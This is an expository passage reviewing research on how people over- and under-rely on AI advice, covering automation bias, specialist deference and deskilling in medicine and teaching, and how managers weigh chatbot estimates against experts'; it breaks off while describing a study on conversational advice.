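Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload are not automation bias. Their example is Lavender, an AI system that proposed targets to the Israeli military during the war in Gaza. Analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some targets before approving them. To the extent that the analysts had no reasonable chance to verify the proposals, Jovchevski and colleagues attribute the resulting killings to wrongful use or misuse of the system, not to the analysts' bias. Likewise, if an insurer gives its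 assessors one minute for each claim, their agreement with the software is weak evidence of bias.

### When people reject good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants made forecasts, such as how well applicants to a business school would do as students, and chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They seem to have forgiven a human forecaster's mistakes more easily.

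Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. They gave people the same kind of numerical advice but said it came from either an algorithm or other people. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

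The two sets of experiments are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while participants in the study by Logg and colleagues mostly judged advice without seeing how it turned out. In the work by Dzindolet and others, people at first expected the automated aid to do better, then trusted it less as they noticed its errors. People who trust a system too much can therefore come to trust it too little after seeing it make a mistake.

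Automation bias can last in a workplace partly because many of an automated system's mistakes go unnoticed. The bank employee who dismissed a correct fraud warning had lost trust in the software after noticing four false ones. If it had missed four frauds instead, she might never have found out, and her trust would not have fallen.

The form of the advice also matters. Parasuraman and Manzey found more bias when a system recommended a specific action than when it only helped with the analysis, and also when it did not show a confidence level for each case. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts with more professional experience, and those who were more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. This makes them less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to benefit from correct advice.

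### Which error is more common

Counts like the one by Hemmer and colleagues, which reportedly found more underreliance than overreliance, depend partly on how good the AI is. When the AI is better than the person, the person has more chances to underrely, because there are more cases in which they should switch to the AI's answer than cases in which they should keep their own. Nadia, the invented insurance assessor, rejected good advice 10 times and accepted bad advice 9 times, so she underrelied slightly more often. But she had 22 chances to underrely and only 12 to overrely, so she rejected 45 per cent of the good advice and accepted 75 per cent of the bad. The counts and the rates are both correct, but they suggest opposite remedies.

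The kind of decision also matters. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI agents. In one part of the game, the players gave their own answer, saw suggestions from two agents and then settled on a final answer. Underreliance was more common than overreliance, at 3.9 per cent against 1.7 per cent. It rose to 64.5 per cent when one agent repeated the team's own wrong answer, which often led the team to ignore the right answer from the other agent.

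In another part of the game, the AI agents could answer without asking the players, whose only control was to mute an agent for the rest of the match. Players tended to rely on the AI for too long. Compared with the best possible timing, 73 per cent of their decisions to mute came too late and 18 per cent too early. The early decisions were larger mistakes, coming almost ten questions too soon on average in a round of twenty. Yet the same skilled players were often too sceptical of the AI when it made suggestions they could inspect.

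These players had specialist knowledge, recorded their own answer before they saw the AI's suggestions, and quickly learned whether an answer was right. A manager who asks a chatbot for a delivery date usually has none of these advantages, so findings that such players relied too little on AI are weak evidence that she will be too sceptical.

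## When specialists defer to AI, and what it does to their skill

An engineer who expects a control system to take twelve months may see a chatbot's estimate of five and lower his own to seven before his manager hears from him. He need not be careless or afraid to do this. He looks for reasons why the two estimates differ and finds a few, such as that the programming might go faster than last time. He settles on seven months and soon regards the figure as his own. The estimate he sends his manager has his name on it and doesn't mention the chatbot.

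In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the 28 experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates a sample below that limit, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. When the experts could see the AI's figure, it influenced their final estimates almost as much as their own earlier figure did (statistical weights of 0.44 and 0.55). Their average confidence rating also rose, from 3.30 out of 5 when they worked alone to 3.64 with the AI.

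On average, the experts had reason to be more confident. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But the AI was highly accurate on only about half of the images, and the experts also moved towards its figure when that figure was poor, though less far. In 38 estimates, an expert started on the correct side of the 25 per cent line and followed the AI to the wrong side. Someone who received only the final estimates could not have identified these cases.

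Experts with more than 15 years in the field relied on AI less than equally confident experts with less than five years, scoring about 0.18 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, where the average was 0.51.

### Teachers and the wrong mark

Specialists also have to check finished work produced by AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how well 1,339 teachers in Greece did this. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in a suitable subject, with five answers, a list of which were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the work deserved 8, while in the lenient version, one was correct and the work deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the others that an AI grading system had. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

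The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. In the harsh version, the average distance was 1.39 points when the given mark of 5 supposedly came from a colleague and 1.59 when it supposedly came from an AI. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or corrected it to the fair mark of 8, these averages would mean that 46 in 100 kept a colleague's mark and 53 in 100 kept an AI's.

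Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap by 22 per cent, or 0.30 points, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. Without that adjustment, the difference is 14 per cent, or 0.20 points. In both cases, the label added a modest effect to a larger one, since teachers also left much of a colleague's mistake uncorrected.

In the lenient version, the average distance was 1.94 points with the colleague's label and 1.82 with the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On its own, this estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when the researchers analysed both versions together, the AI label increased the distance significantly more when the mark was harsh. Under both labels, teachers corrected lenient mistakes less fully than harsh ones, perhaps because they dislike taking marks away from a student.

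According to the researchers, teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73 per cent of the label's effect in the harsh version. This explanation is less certain than the result. The teachers rated the grader only after marking the work, so those who had kept the 5 may have rated the AI highly to justify their decision. The paper also reports that teachers on average rated the colleague as more able than the AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more competent.

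The AI label had the clearest effect on teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who described themselves as good with technology (0.49). The effect was small, and could have been zero, among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers and those less confident with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou calls this pattern counterintuitive and concerning, because the people who bring AI into schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. The paper's interpretation is more cautious, because the uncertainty ranges for some of these groups overlap, including those for the two age groups. The experiment therefore does not firmly establish that younger teachers defer more than older ones.

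The same teachers expressed little enthusiasm for AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, their ratings averaged −1.03 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.33 for how ethical it would be. A head teacher who asked them whether they trusted such a system would have heard mostly doubts, and might have expected them to check its marks strictly.

Teachers could easily work out the fair mark from the list of correct answers, since four correct answers out of five make 8. Those who kept the 5 therefore had the knowledge and evidence to correct it. Real marking is harder, and the researchers point out that ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness could make teachers rely more on the AI or prompt them to think more independently. No real student's grade was at stake, so the experiment shows a reluctance to overrule the AI, but not how often that reluctance harms students.

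### Doctors and wrong advice

An earlier experiment found much larger effects among doctors. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. As Sánchez describes it, the radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten images, which established the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones.

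Sánchez warns against applying these figures to ordinary screening. The AI was simulated, no patient was affected, and a system in clinical use makes far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40. But the experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can get most of the cases wrong in which a source they have learned to trust makes a wrong suggestion.

Using AI can also make specialists more likely to miss what it misses. Sánchez reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service each examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers typically found 71 per cent when working alone and 39 per cent when using the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

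In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice made doctors' diagnoses less accurate by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what looks like deference to AI is therefore deference to advice in general. The source still matters to an organisation, because a colleague usually advises on a few cases, while one AI system can give the same wrong answer to every specialist who consults it. If three engineers consult the same chatbot and all leave out certification, the manager may take their agreement as strong evidence for the five-month plan.

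### Specialists who improve on AI advice or discount it

Doctors in one experiment did much better than the AI that advised them. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American intensive-care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians decided how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had already rated every available treatment without seeing the AI's advice. In an analysis of 6,928 past patients, the AI's recommendations had looked better overall than the treating doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. The researchers chose complex cases because doctors most need help with them.

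Without advice, the physicians chose one of the best treatments in 47.1 per cent of decisions. When they saw a single recommended treatment, they did so in 56.3 per cent, an improvement that could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been only 31.8 per cent, so they were using the advice selectively.

The recommendation still influenced the physicians, who chose exactly the treatment it named in 26.8 per cent of decisions, compared with 8.0 per cent without advice. This increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. However, when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, for example by accepting the amount of fluid but changing the drugs. These adapted plans were among the best much more often than plans further from the recommendation were. Some physicians wrote that the advice had made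 them think harder about the patient. In a log that recorded only whether physicians followed the AI, these adapted plans would appear as overrides, and the AI's influence would not be visible.

Advice about what to avoid worked less well. Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid chose one of the best treatments in 42.9 per cent of decisions. When the list wrongly warned against good treatments, they chose those treatments in 4.1 per cent of decisions, compared with 15.5 per cent among physicians without AI. The experts' ratings are also only a substitute for the outcome that matters, patient survival.

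Other specialists make too little use of AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) tested professional radiologists. Seeing AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but seeing case information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

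This second mistake can make people too confident. Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the image. The radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, and the AI gives the same odds. If the two relied on separate evidence, she could multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If both relied on the same shadow in the same way, the probability is still 80 per cent. The manager makes the same mistake if she counts the chatbot's plan and the engineer's revised estimate as two separate opinions.

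Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. This conclusion may not extend to every kind of work. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw a single recommendation did at least as well as unaided physicians and far better than the AI's advice alone. The trivia teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* also found the correct answer in 5.5 per cent of cases where neither they nor the AI had it at first.

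The radiology result and the mammography experiment conflict less than they seem to. Agarwal and colleagues studied how radiologists weigh AI predictions in general, while the large drops that Dratsch and colleagues found occurred when the advice was wrong. A specialist can give AI too little weight overall and still follow it into errors. Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates that 20 per cent of the cells are tumour cells, the AI's figure is 40, and she moves 30 per cent of the way towards it, to 26. If the AI is usually more accurate than she is, she should move further in most cases, but here even the small move takes her over the 25 per cent line and makes her answer wrong.

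The specialists' tasks also differed between experiments. The sepsis physicians had to choose among 14 to 16 treatments, so they could adapt a poor recommendation, whereas the teachers saw a finished mark and could simply enter it again. Access to contrary evidence cannot explain why the physicians did better, because the teachers had a list that revealed the answer. Perhaps people use advice more critically when the task makes them work out their own decision, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

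### Whether specialists lose skill

When specialists who have used AI work without it, their judgement should return to its earlier level if they were only deferring to the AI, but be worse if they have lost skill. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

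In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. According to Sánchez, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The estimated fall is 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5.

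The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Sánchez mentions seasonal variation, trends over time and changes in the mix of patients. For example, once doctors had the software, they may have used it for patients they thought more likely to have adenomas, which would lower the detection rate among the rest. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors, but they could not adjust for doctors' unrecorded reasons for using the software.

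Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. If AI did cause the fall, it seems more likely that doctors had become used to the software's marks and fallen into the habit of searching less thoroughly. This fits an eye-tracking study by Troya and others, which found that people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. Specialists still disagree about how to interpret the Polish result. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary from February 2026, advises caution, while *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review published that July, cites emerging evidence that skill may decline.

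A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens after doctors stop using the software. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers recorded the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

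| Phase | Less experienced doctors | Experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| With AI | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| After AI | 36.3% | 27.2% |

While doctors used the software, the increase in how often they found polyps was statistically significant only for the less experienced group. After the software was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate before the software was introduced. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps less often than at the start and three found them more often.

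Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of the Polish study to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A decline that lasts only as long as doctors use the software would fit both results. The Polish situation is closer to ordinary working life, because an organisation that adopts AI usually keeps it. Its specialists would then perform at the lower level whenever the system was unavailable or unsuitable.

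Other explanations are possible. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the software, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, and people who don't depend on a tool are unlikely to lose skill by using it. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which the Polish measure could include, and with only 13 doctors it could have missed a small change. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced, but the doctors may have improved for other reasons during that time. The evidence so far does not establish a lasting loss of skill. It also comes only from colonoscopy, a visual task, so it cannot show whether an engineer who starts every estimate from a chatbot's plan gets worse at estimating.

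### Why a specialist out of practice is a weaker check

To catch an AI system's mistake, a specialist usually has to do some of the system's work. A doctor has to spot the polyp that the system didn't mark, and an engineer has to know that certification is necessary to notice that a plan leaves it out. If specialists become less able to do this work, they still check the system's output but catch fewer mistakes.

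An organisation may not notice that its specialists are losing skill, because its overall results remain good. Suppose software finds 95 of every 100 faulty welds, and an inspector who examines the welds it passed by hand finds 70 per cent of the faulty ones it missed. Together they miss 1.5 faults in 100. If the inspector gets out of practice and finds only 40 per cent of what the software missed, they miss 3. Their combined detection rate falls only from 98.5 to 97 per cent, but twice as many faults reach customers. Better software makes the decline harder to notice, because it leaves fewer missed faults on which to test the inspector.

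The effects of deference and lost practice can combine. In the eye-tracking study, breast-screening readers found most of the unmarked cancers without AI but far fewer when they used it. A reader whose unaided ability had also declined would be even less able to catch cancers the AI missed.

The manager can't easily notice any of this. She trusts the engineer because he has built two control systems, and that will still be true in five years, even if he starts every estimate until then from a chatbot's plan. She can judge from his job title and experience what he once knew how to do, but nobody will know how well he still does it unless someone occasionally sees him work without AI.

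Even a specialist in full practice can't catch every kind of failure. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't judge its overall performance.

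### What happens to juniors

Less experienced people often gain most from AI while they are using it. In the Norwegian trial, only the less experienced doctors improved. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* reports a similar result for five trainees, who found adenomas in 51.5 per cent of 33 examinations with AI and 27.2 per cent of 81 without it. The study was small and retrospective, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Less experienced people's performance may also suffer most when AI is wrong, as it did for the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment.

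Pedersen and colleagues expected the improvement to last after they removed the software, as it would if the marks on the screen had taught the doctors what to look for. The less experienced doctors found polyps somewhat more often at the end than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination. The three of the seven who had found polyps least often at the start did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the group's average rose partly because they contributed less to it. With so few examinations from them, the trial could also have missed a modest lasting benefit.

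The trial doesn't show that AI held back their learning either. On average, about 17 months passed between the first phase and the last, long enough that one might expect junior doctors to improve. But an earlier study by Schult and others found that trainees' detection rates stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies, so some of the Norwegian doctors may already have reached that point. A comparison group that trained without AI would have shown whether the software made a difference.

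There is still good reason to worry about how juniors learn. A trainee learns where her judgement is weak when she searches for a polyp herself and a supervisor tells her she missed one. If software marks the polyp first, she can't tell whether she would have seen it. The lead engineer knows to allow for certification because a laboratory once rejected his first two prototypes. A junior who corrects chatbot plans may learn to add a line for certification without understanding why it takes so long, and may then not notice when a plan allows too little time.

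AI can also make it harder for managers to judge who has become a specialist. If a junior employee using AI gets results close to a senior colleague's, a manager may reasonably give her the same work. But because the AI helped produce those results, they don't show whether she could check the AI's work. The manager may put her in charge of approving its output before anyone has seen how she decides without it.

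Pedersen and colleagues recommend using detection software mainly for trainees and doctors early in their careers, because they benefit most. This makes sense for the patients those doctors examine now. But trainees also have the most left to learn, and if they use the software for every examination, they will get the least practice at finding polyps on their own.

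## How non-specialists weigh an AI answer against a specialist's

The manager who got an estimate of twelve months from her engineer and five from a chatbot can't check either one, because she can't work out the date herself. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) points out that people decide when to override an AI using knowledge it can't observe, such as local circumstances and practical experience. Here the engineer has that knowledge because he dealt with the test laboratory last time, but the manager has only his account of it.

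She therefore has to judge the advisers instead of the advice, and the usual clues can mislead her. She remembers the engineer's late projects but has no such record for the chatbot, because she has only used it for emails and meeting notes, which it handles well. The engineer would benefit from a comfortable deadline, while the chatbot seems to have nothing to gain. A vice-president of Confluent, a data software company, told ITPro for *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* that under pressure AI "can feel like a neutral voice". Checking the plan for contradictions may not help either, because a plan that leaves out certification can still be consistent.

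A non-specialist can sometimes check a fact behind an estimate even when she can't check the estimate itself. For example, she could phone the laboratory and ask how long its queue is. If she doesn't, she can only choose between the two estimates based on her opinion of the AI and the specialist.

### How a second adviser dilutes the first

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, describe this situation with a mathematical model. A decision maker starts with a guess of her own and receives advice from a specialist. She may also consult a personal AI assistant. She then averages what she has, giving more weight to the sources she believes are more precise. Without the AI, her decision is:

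decision = (μ + r_A × S_A) / (1 + r_A)

With the AI, it is:

decision = (μ + r_A × S_A + r_P × S_P) / (1 + r_A + r_P)

Here μ is her first guess, S_A is the specialist's advice and S_P is the AI's. The numbers r_A and r_P are how precise she believes the specialist and the AI to be, relative to her own guess. Precision is the inverse of variance, so an r_A of 2 means that she expects the specialist's squared error to average half of hers.

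Suppose the manager would have guessed 6 months. The engineer estimates 12 and the chatbot's answer is 5. She considers the engineer twice as precise as her own guess (r_A = 2) and the chatbot three times as precise (r_P = 3). If she consults only the engineer, she promises (6 + 24) / 3 = 10 months. If she also consults the chatbot, she promises (6 + 24 + 15) / 6 = 7.5 months. The weight on the engineer's estimate falls from two thirds to one third.

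Her opinion of the engineer is the same in both calculations. He loses half his influence only because she has added another adviser. She could sincerely say that she trusts him as much as ever, and a survey of her trust in him would show no change.

The 7.5 months would be the best figure she could get from the three numbers if the chatbot's estimates really were three times as precise as her own and its errors were unrelated to the engineer's. She shows automation bias if she overestimates the chatbot's precision. If the correct r_P were only 0.5, for instance, she should have promised 9.3 months.

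The model also doesn't account for the reasons behind each estimate. It treats 12 and 5 as two estimates of the same thing, but the chatbot's plan covers less work because it leaves out certification. If the laboratory told the manager that certification takes 6 months, she could add that to the plan's 5 and get 11. That would be much closer to the engineer's estimate than 7.5, and she would not have to decide whom to trust.

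Liu and Sinchaisri extend the model to a decision maker who believes that the AI knows things about her own situation that the specialist doesn't. Suppose the manager's chatbot has access to her emails and old project plans, and she thinks that half of her uncertainty about the date concerns things that the chatbot knows and the engineer doesn't. With the other numbers unchanged, she now promises 6.2 months, and the weight she gives the engineer's estimate drops to about 15 per cent. Her belief causes this change even if the chatbot made no use of the emails.

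### Why a specialist might exaggerate

An engineer who notices that his advice is being diluted may start to exaggerate. Liu and Sinchaisri calculate what an adviser should say if he wants the final decision to be as close as possible to a target. They assume at first that he knows what the AI will recommend, which is often realistic because he can ask the same chatbot the same question. He doesn't know whether the decision maker will consult it.

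If the manager consults the chatbot half the time and the engineer wants her to promise 12 months, he should tell her 17.1 months. Three of the 5.1 extra months make up for her low first guess, and he would need to add those even without a chatbot. The other 2.1 months offset the effect of the chatbot's figure.

| What the engineer says | What she promises without the chatbot | What she promises with it |
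|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 | 7.5 |
| 15 months | 12 | 8.5 |
| 17.1 months | 13.4 | 9.2 |
| 25.5 months | 19 | 12 |

If he knew whether she would use the chatbot, he could get exactly 12 months by saying 15 if she wouldn't and 25.5 if she would. Because he doesn't know, he has to choose a number in between, and she promises either too much time or too little. In this example, the uncertainty hurts him most when she consults the chatbot about two thirds of the time. The model also implies that he should exaggerate less if she trusts the chatbot overwhelmingly, because nothing he says would then make much difference.

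In the model, exaggerating brings her promise closer to 12 months. The average squared distance falls from about 12 when the engineer says 12 months to 4.9 when he says 17.1. An engineer who cares about the customer therefore has a reason to give a figure he doesn't believe.

But the calculation assumes that the manager takes his figure at face value. Suppose she finds out that he pads his estimates and halves the precision she credits to engineers, from 2 to 1. If she also has the chatbot's plan, she now promises 7.6 months when he says 17.1, almost the same as she promised before when he honestly said 12. When an honest colleague says 12, she now promises 6.6. Once some specialists exaggerate, the manager has good reason to discount all of them, which hurts the honest ones most.

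The same formula would serve an engineer who thinks the job takes twelve months but would like eighteen. Liu and Sinchaisri allow the adviser's target to be the truth, an imperfect estimate of it or an institution's own objective. In each case the manager would see an inflated number and couldn't tell from it what the engineer really thought. Anyone who later used the 17.1 months on file to plan another project would also be misled.

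Liu and Sinchaisri also consider advisers who lose something by departing from a reference figure, such as their honest estimate. These advisers exaggerate less. An adviser can also try to become more credible. If the engineer showed the manager the laboratory's rejection letters, and she came to regard his estimate as six times as precise as her own guess, his honest estimate of 12 months would lead her to promise 11.1 months without the chatbot and 9.3 with it. That brings her slightly closer to 12 on average than exaggerating to 17.1 does, without misleading her.

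### An experiment with 69 forecasters

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online experiment with 69 people, who took part as a university course assignment. Participants played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They made an initial forecast, received numerical advice and then made a final forecast. The advice was labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, an outside personal AI or a human expert.

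When participants saw advice from both AI sources, the weights that best described their final forecasts were 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the city's system and 0.28 on the personal AI. This fits the assumption that people blend their sources, at least on average. But the researchers pooled everyone's answers, so some participants may have blended their sources while others adopted just one.

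The experiment can't show whether people listen more to AI or to human experts. When participants had only one adviser, they gave a weight of 0.65 to the city's system and 0.55 to both the personal AI and the human expert, with wide margins of error. When the researchers instead averaged each participant's weight of advice, the order reversed, with 0.44 for the human expert and 0.38 for the city's system.

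In some rounds, participants could see the personal AI's advice only if they typed a code within a time limit. They got the advice about 51 per cent of the time when the code had four characters and about 25 per cent when it had ten. Participants differed widely in how often they got it. Over ten such rounds, 20 of the 69 never did and three always did. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 29 people got the advice both times, 28 neither time and 12 exactly once. If everyone had been equally likely to get it each time, about 34 would have got it exactly once. If managers have similarly stable habits, an engineer can learn which of them check his advice with a chatbot, and may exaggerate only to those managers.

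Finally, the researchers tested a simple form of exaggeration. They set the city system's figure as far from the truth as the personal AI's, but in the opposite direction. Participants' final forecasts missed by 24.9 on average, compared with 30.3 when the city's system gave its usual advice. The difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also calculated the exaggerated figure using the correct outcome, which a real adviser wouldn't know.

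The experiment didn't test a conflict between an engineer and a chatbot, because no round showed a human expert and an AI together. The researchers also wrote all the recommendations in advance, so participants compared labelled numbers and couldn't question either adviser.

### When managers and officials get the advice

Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, gave 150 senior executives written cases about investment in research and development. They suggest that AI-based advice affects what decision makers choose and skews how they perceive the outcome. The skewed perception could matter after the decision, because a manager who feels more confident about a project when software supported it has less reason to review it. However, executives reading a written case have no money at risk and can't ask a colleague for another opinion.

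In 2023, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands that compared an algorithm's prediction with an equivalent one from a human expert. They found no sign that people followed the algorithm more than the expert, either in the two experiments with members of the public or in the third, with 1,345 civil servants. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, and the source of the advice made no significant difference.

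The civil servants did not show this selective pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the participants more alert to such bias. The results may therefore understate how selectively officials use advice when there has been no recent scandal.

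Selective use of advice could easily affect the delivery date too. If the manager was hoping to offer the customer delivery in under six months, she may accept the chatbot's plan because it gives her the date she wanted. She might have accepted the same figure just as readily from a consultant, in which case the company would be wrong to conclude that she trusted AI too much.

### When lay people compare AI with professionals

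Lay people often prefer a chatbot's written answers to a professional's, at least when they don't know who wrote them. Schneiders and colleagues reported this for legal advice in 2025, in three experiments with 288 participants. Participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's, while those who knew it were about equally willing to act on either. When asked to tell the two apart, participants did better than chance, so they were not simply mistaking the model for a lawyer.

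Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions, each written by either a doctor or a language model. Physicians had already judged the accuracy of the model's answers. Participants rated the model's accurate answers above the doctors' and its inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors'. They also said they were likely to follow the inaccurate answers, which they had no way to recognise as wrong. Managers have the same difficulty when they judge AI advice outside their own expertise.

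Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) got the opposite result in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*. They wrote advice for eight personal-finance problems in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum. The facts, figures, main reasoning and direction of the recommendation were the same in all three. The 285 American participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to rely on it. The differences were small to moderate, between 0.20 and 0.47 standard deviations.

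The labels explain little of this. Participants still rated the planner's style higher on eight measures when the advice had no label, and correct labels changed little. Wrong labels had some effect. In one comparison, participants who saw the AI-style text under a planner's name rated its quality and its fit to the situation higher than those who saw it without a label.

These studies may have reached different results because they held different things constant. In the legal and medical experiments, people read what a language model and a professional had each written, so they could prefer either one because it covered more or explained things better. Kapadia and colleagues removed that possibility by giving every version the same content. They also chose the tone of each version, making the AI neutral and analytical and the planner structured and based on principles. Their result is evidence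 that people respond to style, but it doesn't show that people prefer real planners to real chatbots, because a chatbot can easily write in a planner's style if asked.

This matters in organisations because the specialist's answer is often less polished than the AI's. The engineer's explanation was a few lines about a laboratory, written between other tasks. If the manager judges the two answers by how complete and readable they are, she will probably choose the AI's, although neither quality is evidence of whether five months is enough.

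### When a human name makes advice more persuasive

A field experiment at a large German savings bank shows how much a person's involvement can add to AI advice. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, trained a model to predict whether borrowers would repay personal loans. It was right for 73 per cent of loans it had not seen before. Twenty-seven bankers assessed some of these loans, then saw the model's risk rating and gave their final advice. This advice differed from the model's in about 30 per cent of cases but was about as accurate overall.

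The researchers then recruited customers visiting two of the bank's branches in autumn 2021. Each customer considered ten loans, with €100 to invest in each, first without advice and then with it. At least a tenth of the participants would receive the real result of one of their decisions. Some customers learned that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. The researchers gave a third group the same advice as the second but told them only that it came from a banker.

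For four of the loans, the AI alone and the banker with the AI gave identical advice. Customers' final decisions matched that advice 68 per cent of the time when they thought it came from the AI alone and 79 per cent when a banker was involved. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the banker's involvement raised agreement by 15.5 percentage points. The analysis covers 130 customers in the three groups, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

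Customers followed joint advice from a banker and an AI about as much as they followed advice described as a banker's. If they had thought the two together would catch more mistakes than either alone, they should have followed the joint advice more. Yang and colleagues conclude from this and a further online experiment that the banker mainly made customers feel more comfortable with the advice and trust it emotionally. The effect was stronger for riskier loans, where people had more reason to want reassurance.

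These customers did better by following the advice more closely, because seven of the ten recommendations were right. If the advice had been bad, the same comfort would have cost them money. In a company, a director could similarly accept a chatbot's plan because an engineer had signed it, even if the engineer had changed nothing important.

The setting may also have favoured the banker. People who visit a branch in person may like dealing with bank staff more than those who do everything online. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT appeared, and customers saw a recommendation and a risk rating rather than having a conversation. They were also investing for themselves, whereas the manager is choosing on behalf of a firm and may have to defend her choice to people who find software more convincing than an engineer.

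### When people admire advice but don't follow it

Live conversations with a recent chatbot produced a different preference but did not change behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how they would divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some received no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

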